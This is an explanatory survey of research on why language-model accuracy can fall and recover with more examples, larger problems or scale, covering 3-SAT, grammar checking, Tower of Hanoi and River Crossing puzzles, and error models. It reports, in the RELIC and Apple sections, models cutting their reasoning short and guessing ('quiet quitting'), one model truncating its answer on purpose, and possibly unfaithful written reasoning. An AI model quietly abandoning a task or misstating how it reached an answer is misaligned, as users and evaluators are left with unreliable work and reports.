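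Dwivedi and Soni propose that a few examples lead the model to deliberate and that more examples return it to short answers. A simpler explanation is that one, two or three examples can't cover four categories, so the model may have favoured the ones it had seen. Neither explanation involves retrieving the wrong task, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The other models had different curves. Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini changed little, and Llama 4 Scout fluctuated below its zero-shot score. Llama 3.1 8B had a peak instead of a valley, rising from 0.525 with no examples to 0.865 with one and falling back to 0.553 with eight.

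*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) also tested Llama 3.3 70B, in compressed form, and found a much smaller drop. The model's accuracy at sorting Ukrainian news fell from 58.3% to 55.9% with examples, which was not statistically significant. Across the ten models that gave usable answers, examples raised accuracy by an average of 24 points on news and 3.4 points on court decisions. Ovcharov did not vary the number of examples, so the study can't show whether any model would have recovered with more examples.

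A drop in performance with one example may also depend on which example the tester picked. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) found that one example could give better or worse results than none, depending on which was chosen. Examples can also bias a model towards one label. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) used one example per class and found that Llama 3.1 8B was right on 88% of the positive cases but only 29% of one type of negative case. Qwen 2.5 had the opposite bias. A single example can also fix a failure, and on some tasks it reverses a tendency for larger models to do worse.

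Many recent models gain little from examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that strong models generally solved maths problems as well or better without them. In *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, models trained to follow instructions gained little from four or eight examples and sometimes did slightly worse. Adding many more examples does not guarantee a recovery either. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that the score on one benchmark fell from 86.3% to 82.3% as the number of examples grew from eight to several hundred, and that the answers contained more formatting errors.

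Steady improvement is also common. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) tested Qwen3 and Evo2, a model trained on DNA, on bit-string puzzles. Accuracy generally rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples. This is compatible with Lin and Lee's account, since abstract puzzles probably resemble few tasks that a model could retrieve by mistake.

Modern prompts also tend to describe the task, but Lin and Lee's model leaves these descriptions out. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, add them to a similar Bayesian model and measure how many examples a description is worth. In one case, a very specific description with a 10% chance of referring to the wrong task was worth about 5 examples on its own. Alongside 100 examples, which provide evidence of whether the description applies, it was worth about 84 more.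 A reliable description should make the first few examples less likely to mislead a model, but a wrong one could cause a bad retrieval.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models use descriptions as well as an optimal predictor would. Most came close only with reasoning, and without it, all underused highly specific descriptions. The optimal predictor in Lin and Lee's theorem may therefore poorly predict how models behave when they answer without reasoning.

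There is little direct evidence from the newest models. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on puzzles about positions in a graph, with little or no reasoning allowed. The stronger models improved substantially with more examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32. The paper tested only 0, 2, 8 and 32 examples, so it would have missed a dip that occurs only when the prompt contains one example, like the dip in GPT-3's LAMBADA scores.

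## When the problem itself is hardest in the middle: random 3-SAT

A system that uses one method throughout can still do worst in the middle if the problem is hardest there. The best-studied example is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that gets harder and then easier as the number of constraints grows. Computer scientists found this hard range decades before anyone tested language models on it.

A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false, and clauses that each list three variables or their opposites. An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if at least one item in each clause is true. For example:

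(A or B or not C) and (not A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C) and (A or not B or not C)

Each clause rules out one of the eight possible assignments. The first rules out the one where A and B are false and C is true. The four assignments in which A and C have the same value survive, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding the other four possible clauses would rule these out too and make the formula unsatisfiable.

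### Why the middle is hardest

The main influence on difficulty is α, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. To make a random formula, a program picks three variables for each clause and negates each with a probability of one half. An assignment violates a random clause one time in eight, so a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses has on average

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

solutions. As Gamarnik (2026) notes in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, the probability that a formula has any solution can't exceed this average.

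| α | Average solutions, 10 variables | Average solutions, 75 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 76 trillion |
| 4.27 | 3.3 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.002 | practically 0 |

Almost all large formulas have a solution when α is below about 4.267, and almost none do when it is above. With 75 variables, roughly half the formulas near that point have no solution, but the average number of solutions is still about 10,000 because a few formulas have enormous numbers of them. Gamarnik reports that Carenini, and shortly afterwards OpenAI, proved in 2026 that a fixed threshold exists for every clause size of three or more. The value 4.267 comes from a statistical physics calculation.

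A typical SAT solver gives one variable a value, works out which other values that forces, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. At low α, solutions are so common that early guesses usually work out. At high α, contradictions appear after a few guesses, so the solver can quickly discard whole branches. Near the threshold, a wrong guess may not lead to a contradiction until much later. *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026) describes the solutions there as shattering into many small clusters, which then vanish. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) ran the solver MiniSat on 75-variable formulas and found that the median number of guesses peaked near α = 4.26.

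### How language models did across the ratios

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. They generated 60,000 formulas with 3 to 10 variables and ratios from 1 to 11. The ratios increased in steps as fine as 0.1 up to 6, and in steps of 1 after that. The experiments used about 5,000 of the formulas, roughly 25 for each combination of size and ratio. Some prompts gave the formula as lists of numbers. Others turned it into a menu puzzle, in which each diner is content if the order includes a dish they like or leaves out one they dislike.

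In the decision version, the model only had to say whether a solution existed, while in the search version it had to produce one or say there was none. All five models did well at low and high ratios and worse in between. In the search version, every model except R1 fell to about 10% in the hard region, and three worked examples in the prompt didn't help. That fall is much larger than noise would explain, and the decision version showed a similar trend.

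Hazra and colleagues plot R1's accuracy as a curve and don't give percentages by region. They report that R1 struggled in the hard region but still scored higher there than the other models did in the easy regions. R1 was good at recognizing that a formula had a solution but often failed to find one.

Two simpler puzzles serve as controls. In 2-SAT each clause has two items, and in Horn-SAT each clause has at most one variable that isn't negated. Both have a threshold like that of 3-SAT, but fast methods can solve every case. R1 was almost perfect on both, with no dip. The other models dipped around the 2-SAT threshold of α = 1 and showed no clear pattern on Horn-SAT. The 2-SAT test started at α = 1, so it had no points below the theoretical threshold, although formulas this small usually still have a solution at that ratio.

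In the first version of the study, *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024), GPT-4's accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region and recovered at high ratios. The other models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, stayed low at high ratios, so their results show a cliff rather than a valley. When GPT-4 only had to translate the menu puzzle into a formula for a solver, its accuracy was close to 100% at every ratio, so its difficulty was in solving the puzzle rather than understanding it.

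### Shortcuts or a hard problem?

One explanation for the dip is that models use shortcuts that work at low and high α but are unreliable near the threshold. At low α, a model can pick values one clause at a time and rarely get stuck, and at high α it can just answer that there is no solution. Hazra and colleagues suggest that models may associate long inputs with unsatisfiable formulas, and they saw some models declare a formula unsatisfiable because it looked complex.

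Alternatively, the models may search for a solution as a solver would, and do worst where a solver needs the most steps. A solver takes longer near the threshold but stays just as accurate, and with 10 variables it could check all 1,024 assignments. A language model, however, can make a mistake at each step, so a longer search is more likely to fail. If each step were 99% reliable, a search of 20 steps would succeed 82% of the time and one of 200 steps only 13%.

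The evidence suggests that the four weaker models used shortcuts. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o chose values greedily, without backtracking. The 2-SAT dip is also hard to explain otherwise, since a sound method has little trouble with such small formulas at any ratio.

Zhang and colleagues tested for shortcuts more directly with pairs of 3-SAT formulas that differed by one small edit, such as negating a single variable in one clause. One formula in each pair was satisfiable and the other was not, but their ratios were almost the same, so models could not use length or α to guess the answer. With 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 scored around 50%, no better than chance. These problems were also fairly hard, because their ratios of 3.5 to 4 were close to the threshold. But Claude Opus 4 failed almost completely on similar 2-SAT pairs with more than 10 variables, and intrinsic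 difficulty does not explain that failure well.

R1's results fit the second explanation better. Its written reasoning included guessing, working out consequences and backtracking, and its accuracy dipped on 3-SAT but not on the two puzzles with fast methods. The other models did better on formulas with a higher satisfiability ratio (the share of all possible assignments that satisfy the formula), as we would expect if they were partly relying on luck. R1's accuracy hardly changed with this ratio, which is good evidence that it wasn't just trying plausible assignments.

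This steadiness doesn't show that R1's search was sound. The comparison included only satisfiable formulas, so it didn't test whether R1 could establish that a formula had no solution. A model that made mistakes at the same rate whatever the number of solutions would also look steady. In the failures that Hazra and colleagues examined, R1 gave up before exploring every branch, overlooked one clause out of 48, and treated a variable as still set after backtracking past it. Such mistakes are avoidable in principle, since Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* that a transformer can decide 3-SAT by writing out a search with backtracking.

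Neither explanation requires a badly timed switch between methods like the one in the mixture model. If R1 searches at every ratio, it never switches. A model that relies on shortcuts does switch, from picking values to answering "no", but the second shortcut becomes more accurate as α rises. That improvement alone can produce the recovery, as in early ascent.

Late switching may still have deepened the dip. At the ratio where half the formulas are unsatisfiable, always answering "no" would score 50% in the search version. A score near 10% at that ratio would mean the models kept proposing wrong assignments when "no" was the better guess. This is only suggestive, because the lowest scores may have come at smaller ratios, where "no" is usually wrong.

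### Whether the dip persists in newer models

On larger formulas, the accuracy of most newer models falls as the ratio rises and does not recover. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and o1, on the decision version with 75 variables, using 320 formulas at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the ratio. Their accuracy was therefore close to 100% at 3.5 and close to zero from 5 upwards, and a high score at 3.5 was not evidence of skill.

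GPT-5 was the main exception. It answered "satisfiable" less often as α rose, but the change was later and more gradual than it should have been. All the formulas at ratios of 5 and 5.5 were unsatisfiable, so fewer "satisfiable" answers meant higher accuracy. This implies at least a small recovery beyond the threshold, and the mixture model would predict that such a recovery comes with a late change of answer. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't trace which method GPT-5 used, and they tested no ratios above 5.5.

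Problem size was a bigger obstacle than the ratio. GPT-5 got both formulas right in 79% of pairs with 25 variables but 35% with 50 variables, where only about a fifth of the runs finished before timing out. Part of such a decline could come from models abandoning a valid method when problems get larger, which Petty et al. found on other tasks.

Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, found a similar failure at high ratios in formulas of 12 to 30 variables. Llama 3.3, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 correctly classified 92%, 100% and 38% of satisfiable formulas with a ratio of about 3. Mistral gave no answer to 58% of these. On unsatisfiable formulas with a ratio of about 6, which are easy for a solver, the three models scored 27%, 0% and 2%. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model, reached its limit of about 16,000 tokens on every such formula it answered, and got under 4% right.

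Verma also separated difficulty from the ratio by building two families of unsatisfiable formulas with almost the same α. A solver hit up to 51 times as many contradictions on one family as on the other. If difficulty for a solver predicted difficulty for a model, all the models should have done worse on the harder family. Llama 3.3 and Mistral did worse by 20 and 17 points, but Llama 4 did better by 32. This weakens the hard-band explanation for these three models, but it provides little evidence about R1, which Verma didn't test.

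Studies disagree partly because they score answers differently. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) warns that a model can get a deceptively high score by answering "satisfiable" too often, and therefore also requires a valid assignment. That check exposes lucky guesses on satisfiable formulas, but unsatisfiable formulas have no equally short proof to check. A correct answer of "unsatisfiable" could still be a guess, so a recovery at high α is weaker evidence of ability than a high score at low α in the search version.

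The clearest valley thus comes from formulas of at most 10 variables and models from early 2025 or before. The newest OpenAI model in these studies is GPT-5, from August 2025, so these studies don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 still dip. R1 did much better than its contemporaries on 10-variable formulas, so any dip in a current model would probably appear only with larger ones. A model allowed to run a solver might not dip.

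### Using theory to choose the test points

Suppose a model scores 10% on 75-variable formulas with clause-to-variable ratios between 3.8 and 4.8, and 90% at all other ratios. A tester who tries only ratios of 2, 6 and 10 sees 90% each time and concludes that the ratio doesn't matter. Testing more formulas at those three ratios would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. One extra test at 4.267 would reveal the dip, and the tester can get that number from theory before running the model.

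The theoretical threshold applies to large formulas, but in small ones the change comes earlier or later. With three variables we can calculate where it happens, because each random clause rules out one of eight assignments. The chance that a formula is unsatisfiable is 48% with 19 clauses and 53% with 20, so it reaches 50% at a ratio of about 6.5. The grid above would have a point very close to that ratio. Hazra and colleagues combined formulas of 3 to 10 variables, which probably made their dip wider than it would be at a single size.

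The band also narrows as formulas grow, which makes it easier to miss. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025), which applies the idea to puzzles written in English, locates the band by generating random problems and finding the settings at which between 35% and 65% are satisfiable. A tester can do the same with a solver for any size of formula, without running the model.

Existing benchmarks test different ranges of ratios. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) describes two of these benchmarks. RandCSPBench covers 3-SAT ratios from 3 to 5 in steps of 0.1, which shows the threshold in detail and some of the range on either side. One part of G4SATBench sets every formula to the estimated threshold, so it measures performance in the hard band but can't show whether there is a dip. *BeyondBench* uses ratios from 2.5 to 4.5, so it would show a model's performance dropping near the threshold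 but miss a recovery at 6.

Theory predicts which ratios are hardest for solvers, but a model may do worst at other ratios. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study that almost always answered "satisfiable" did worst at ratios of 5 and above, where problems become easier for solvers again. A grid concentrated around 4.267 would have shown the start of that failure but not its full extent, so the grid also needs a few points far from the threshold on both sides.

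## Models that change method as problems grow, with no recovery

Random 3-SAT can produce a dip even if a model uses the same method throughout. Models can also change method as problems grow while their accuracy falls and stays low. In the mixture model, accuracy recovers only if the system moves towards a method that still works at larger sizes. If a model moves from a sound method to guessing instead, we should expect a cliff or a steady decline.

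The studies below tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models can probably handle larger problems, but these studies don't show whether newer models change method in the same way.

### Checking strings against a grammar

The best direct evidence comes from *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether eight models could tell if a string of invented words obeyed an invented grammar. Each grammar is a list of replacement rules. In a small example, S becomes A B, A becomes C D, B becomes E F, and C, D, E and F become the words t43, t51, t66 and t72. Starting from S, these rules can only produce "t43 t51 t66 t72", so the same words in another order would be invalid. Larger grammars allow many strings.

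A sound method either finds a series of replacements that leads from S to the string or proves that none exists. Standard algorithms do this by trying every rule at every split point of every substring. The number of steps is proportional to the number of rules and the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long takes about eight times as many steps.

Petty and colleagues generated 200 random grammars, each with up to 500 rules that split a symbol in two and up to 500 that turn a symbol into a word. For each grammar, they aimed for ten valid and ten invalid strings at every length from 1 to 50. To save money, they gave o3 and the three open models at most two valid and two invalid strings per length. The scores below weight valid and invalid strings equally, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

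| Model | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4% | 1.9 |
| o4-mini | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9% | 3.3 |

The DeepSeek model had a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, which is very little for a reasoning model, so its score may understate its ability.

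Most models did well on short strings and small grammars. Accuracy fell fastest between lengths 5 and 15, depending on the model, and then stayed near chance. The test covered every length, so a sparse grid can't explain the absence of a valley. Even o3 was tested on up to 800 strings at each length, enough to reveal a ten-point dip. However, if the dip came at a different length for each grammar, averaging over the 200 grammars could have hidden it.

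The average also hides opposite biases. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini called nearly every string of 50 words valid, while GPT-4.1 called most strings invalid at every length. A test with only valid strings would have shown the two smaller models improving on long inputs, although they had just become more likely to answer "yes".

### From derivations to guesses

The three GPT-4.1 models write out their reasoning, so Petty and colleagues could use GPT-5 to classify how the models reached their answers. GPT-5 labeled an answer as rule-based if it gave a full derivation or a rigorous proof that none existed, and as heuristic if it relied on guesswork. A third label covered answers that proposed a program. The share of rule-based answers peaked at short lengths, then fell quickly as the models turned to guessing.

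The amount of reasoning followed a similar path, peaking at lengths of about 4 to 12, depending on the model, and then shrinking. At the peak, the models were using only about a tenth of the tokens available to them. Their reasoning shrank even though, by the cubic rule, a string of 50 words needs about 240 times as many steps as a string of 8. o3 and o4-mini showed the same pattern, which Petty and colleagues call "quiet quitting". Shrinking reasoning may therefore be a useful warning sign for testers.

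In the mixture model, this is a hand-off in the wrong direction, away from the general method. We don't know how much accuracy the models lost by switching, because they also made mistakes when they tried to follow the rules, and a longer derivation offers more chances to make one. To measure the loss from switching at length 30, for example, a tester would have to get the models to keep using the general method and see how often they succeeded. Petty and colleagues suggest that explicit guidance on strategy might help, but they did not try it.

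### How far to trust the labels

To check GPT-5's labels, Petty and colleagues classified 62 answers themselves. GPT-5 agreed with their majority verdict on 83%, compared with 68% for o4-mini, the other model they considered as a judge. With so few answers, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 72% and 90%. The 83% may also be slightly too high, because they used the same 62 answers to choose between the two judges.

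Random errors at this rate would make a change of method look smaller than it was. It would be more concerning if the errors depended on length, which they might. GPT-5 had instructions to label only complete derivations and proofs as rule-based, so a model that started a valid derivation and abandoned it would count as guessing. The labels therefore don't distinguish between giving up on a sound method and adopting a different one. Petty and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that some answers GPT-5 labelled as rule-based may contain invalid steps.

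A model's written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produced its answer. Petty and colleagues consider this risk low because earlier research found unfaithful reasoning mainly where prompts or training pushed a model towards it, and their prompts did not. They did not test this on their own task. The shrinking token counts only partly support the labels, since a shorter answer is less likely to contain a full derivation in any case.

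OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so the only evidence for these two models is their token counts. A sound written method can't take fewer steps on longer strings, so it is reasonable to conclude from the falling counts that the models stopped using one. We can't tell from the counts what they did instead.

Correct answers can also be misleading. The DeepSeek model correctly rejected one string, but did so because the string didn't contain the word t27. That word wasn't in the grammar, so any string containing it would have been invalid.

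The evidence for a change of behaviour is strong for the GPT-4.1 models and somewhat weaker for o3 and o4-mini. Accuracy did not recover in any of these models.

### Addition inside a small model

Researchers can also look for a change of method inside the network. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, did this for addition in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. They tested numbers of one to eight digits, with 1,000 problems for each of the 64 combinations of lengths. Accuracy fell steadily as the numbers got longer, but more slowly when one number had a single digit. Accuracy was also higher when the longer number came first.

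Based on these patterns, they proposed that the model handles three groups of problems differently:

- **Symmetric:** both numbers have the same number of digits.
- **Boundary:** one of the numbers has a single digit.
- **Interior:** all other combinations.

They then tested the idea with activation patching, a way to find which parts of a network affect its answer. They ran the model on one problem and stored its internal values, then ran it on a second problem with a different answer. During the second run, they replaced the output of one attention head (a unit that carries out attention) with the value stored from the first run. If this made the first problem's answer more likely, that head helped produce that answer.

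Repeating this for every head gave a map of the important heads for each combination of digits. The maps were generally similar within a group but differed sharply between groups. The important heads were mostly in layers 14 to 17 for symmetric problems, in early and late layers for boundary problems, and spread throughout the network for interior ones.

These groups don't simply run from small problems to large ones. If the first number has four digits and the second grows from one digit to eight, the problem starts in the boundary group, moves to the interior, becomes symmetric at four digits and returns to the interior at five. The model would change method three times, yet Sun and colleagues report a steady decline in accuracy. If both numbers grow together from two digits to eight, the problem stays symmetric throughout, so their main example of a change, from four-digit to eight-digit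 addition, falls within a single group.

Sun and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and it also calls for caution because they patched only attention heads. In their view, attention heads carry out the algorithm, while the network's other main components, called MLP layers, retrieve facts. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, however, found that in four other models MLP layers affected the answer more than attention heads did, and the few heads that mattered mainly moved information to where the MLP layers could use it.

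That study's "bag of heuristics" suggests another explanation for the different maps. In Llama 3 8B, the circuit it identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on basic arithmetic. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep most of that performance, and the researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron favours all answers between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to different patterns, and together their small contributions make 158 the most likely answer.

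If a model adds numbers with a bag of heuristics, different problems will activate different rules even though the overall method stays the same. A difference between two maps may therefore reflect which rules are active rather than a change of algorithm. But the evidence for such heuristics gives little direct information about long sums. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* used only numbers that fit in one token, up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B, and looked for the circuit using only problems the model got right.

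### Apple's three ranges of difficulty

The best-known study of how reasoning changes with difficulty is Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, from Apple. They used four puzzles of adjustable size:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap two rows of counters by sliding and jumping.
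- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a target pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without explicit reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3, on 25 attempts at each size. The versions without reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both versions scored zero on hard ones.

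These three ranges show which of two models does better, so they aren't evidence that one model changes method. If a system chose between the two models and switched late, its performance could dip and recover in the medium range, but it would still drop sharply in the last range without recovering.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote more reasoning up to a point and then less, like the models in *RELIC*. The decline started close to where their accuracy collapsed. In the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves for *N* disks, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks but failed with nine. Putting the full solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference.

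Claude made more than 100 correct moves on a puzzle with 10 disks but went wrong within 50 moves on one with 12. A model that followed one procedure with a constant risk of error per move would tend to make its first mistake at about the same point in both. Claude's earlier mistake on the larger puzzle suggests that its approach depended on the puzzle's size, but Shojaee and colleagues did not identify the approach it used at each size. Accuracy was near zero at both sizes, so an accuracy curve would not have shown this difference.

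### Objections to the Apple study

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that many of these failures came from the test itself. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and corrected the token calculations after publication.

One objection concerns the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves takes around 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so the answers first exceed the 64,000-token limit at 13 disks. The limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, which need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models stopped early on purpose and quotes one that cut its list short "to avoid making this too long".

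This probably explains some failures but not most of them. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. If a model is only abbreviating its answer, the moves it does write should be correct.

Later experiments are also evidence against the length explanation. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, although the study made only 10 attempts at each size. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens and likewise concluded that token limits were not the main constraint.

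Lawsen also reported, from a small number of trials, that several models could write a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data and that they wanted to test step-by-step reasoning. Both points seem right, but they concern different abilities. A model that can run its own program has a general method that still works when the puzzle is too large for it to write out every move, so a curve measured without tools may not apply to a product that includes them.

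The strongest objection is that Shojaee and colleagues, in their original study, marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible River Crossing puzzles. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and the three-person boat they used. They have since restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and they point out that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

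### A dip caused by changing the boat

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of River Crossing and found what looks like a valley. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with two or three pairs, struggled with four and especially five, and then reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs. They compare the hard cases to the phase transitions found in problems such as 3-SAT.

However, the boat size changed along with the number of pairs. The hard puzzles used a boat for three people, while the largest needed one for four. With four places, a simple routine works for any number of pairs: two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Partners are never separated, so the rule about agents never matters. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings but almost no planning. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and check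 the rule at every step.

Accuracy therefore does fall and then recover as the number of pairs grows, but this can happen without the model changing its method. The published results show no dip when the boat always has four places, and accuracy cannot recover when it always has three because the puzzle becomes impossible at six pairs. Testers can attribute a dip to problem size only if they keep the problem's other features constant.

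### Scylla's "generalization valley"

A curve can also dip and recover because of the quantity it plots. Qi and colleagues designed their benchmark, Scylla, to measure how much models rely on memorized patterns. Its tasks are divided into five levels of complexity, based on how quickly the work needed to solve them grows with input length. At the lowest level, a model might find the smallest number in a list. Higher levels include sorting, finding three or four numbers with a given sum, and finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

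For each task, the model gets 256 familiar inputs and 256 unfamiliar ones. Qi and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, so they approximated familiar inputs by asking each model to make up at least 10,000 test cases. The unfamiliar inputs have similar lengths but use numbers that did not appear in those cases. The benchmark's measure of memorization is the accuracy on familiar inputs minus the accuracy on unfamiliar ones, or zero if the model does better on unfamiliar inputs. The overall score is the accuracy on unfamiliar inputs minus this measure.

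Llama 3 70B's published scores for the five levels are 0.90, 0.88, −0.11, −0.22 and −0.05, so the score falls and then partly recovers. The accuracies in this table are hypothetical, but they produce the same scores:

| Level | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.33 | −0.11 |
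| 4 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 | −0.22 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

The gap between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs peaks at level 4, where Qi and colleagues place the peak for this model, but both accuracies fall with each level. The gap shrinks at level 5 only because the model now fails on most familiar inputs too.

The gap is also an imperfect measure of memorization. Most of the familiar numbers were below 100, while the unfamiliar ones were drawn from a range up to 9,999. Adding and comparing larger numbers is probably harder, so part of the gap may come from the arithmetic. Each level also uses different tasks, so even a real dip in accuracy across the levels would not show how a model's performance changes as a single problem grows.

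### What to expect from a single method

To recognize an unusual accuracy curve, we need to know the curve for a model that uses one method and occasionally makes mistakes. The simplest error model, applied to 3-SAT searches above, assumes that one mistake ruins the answer. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing *T* steps without a mistake is *p*ᵀ. In Lawsen's example with 10,000 tokens, accuracy is about 37% if each token is 99.99% reliable, but below 0.005% if each is 99.9% reliable. Lawsen adds that this calculation ignores a model's ability to adapt to its own limitations.

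Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, found that this formula fits real results poorly, and proposed another. They assume that attention is always slightly misdirected and that these small errors add up over a long task. The total error can point in *q* independent directions, each with a random size that grows in proportion to the task length *c*. The model writes a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold. Accuracy is then the probability that the error stays below the threshold throughout:

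a(c) = P(χ²_q < q / (r c²)).

Here χ²_q is the sum of the squares of *q* standard normal variables, and *r* measures how noisy the model is. If *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to

a(c) = 1 − 2^(−(L/c)²),

where *L* is the length at which accuracy reaches 50%. The table compares this with the simplest error model, taking *L* as 100 for both.

| Task length | Independent errors at each step | Accumulating errors |
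|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

Accumulating errors produce a plateau followed by a steep fall in accuracy. This can look like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model's method and noise level stay the same. Under either formula, accuracy cannot rise again at greater lengths. So if it recovers by more than chance would explain, something else has changed, such as the method or the difficulty of each step.

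Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 at each length. The formula fitted most of the results well, but a version in which errors grew more slowly with length fitted about equally well, so the results support the predicted shape more than the explanation behind it.

In one task, the Tower of Hanoi, the models got an explicit rule for choosing each move and had to list the first *c* moves for 10 disks. Accuracy collapsed on long lists, much as in the Apple study, but it followed the predicted curve. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the collapse comes from accumulated small errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

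This may explain much of what Shojaee and colleagues observed, including their finding that the collapse persisted when they removed the randomness from R1's choice of words. It doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, or why Claude went wrong sooner with 12 disks than with 10. Raju and Netrapalli kept the number of disks fixed, so their test could not show whether models change their approach as the puzzle grows.

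The formula failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added two numbers of equal length. Its errors were erratic, and Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it used different algorithms for different lengths. When they told it to split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure, its accuracy matched the formula again.

This result is the closest in these studies to a change of method that harms accuracy at some lengths but not others. But Raju and Netrapalli inferred the change of algorithm from the accuracy curve. Their new prompt also changed more than the algorithm, because splitting a number into digits changes the tokens the model works with, and that alone could make addition more regular. Labelling the method in each of Gemini's original answers, as Petty and colleagues did for the GPT-4.1 models, would show whether Gemini changes algorithm at the lengths where it makes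 the most errors.

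## Larger models and more training data: performance that falls before it rises

So far, each accuracy curve has followed one model as its inputs changed. Performance can also fall and then recover across models as developers make them larger or train them on more data. A scaling curve plots performance against model size, the amount of training data, or training compute (the total number of calculations used in training). Model size is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in a network, so an 8B model has 8 billion parameters.

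Larger models do better on most tasks. In inverse scaling, larger models do worse, and in U-shaped scaling, performance falls and then rises as model size increases. A U-shaped curve looks like a valley, but each point on it is a separate model.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. Of the 99 entries, 11 won third prizes. None won a larger prize, partly because many entries didn't show convincingly that the failure would matter in practice. People who checked samples of the questions agreed with at least 98% of the official answers, so faulty answer keys don't explain the results.

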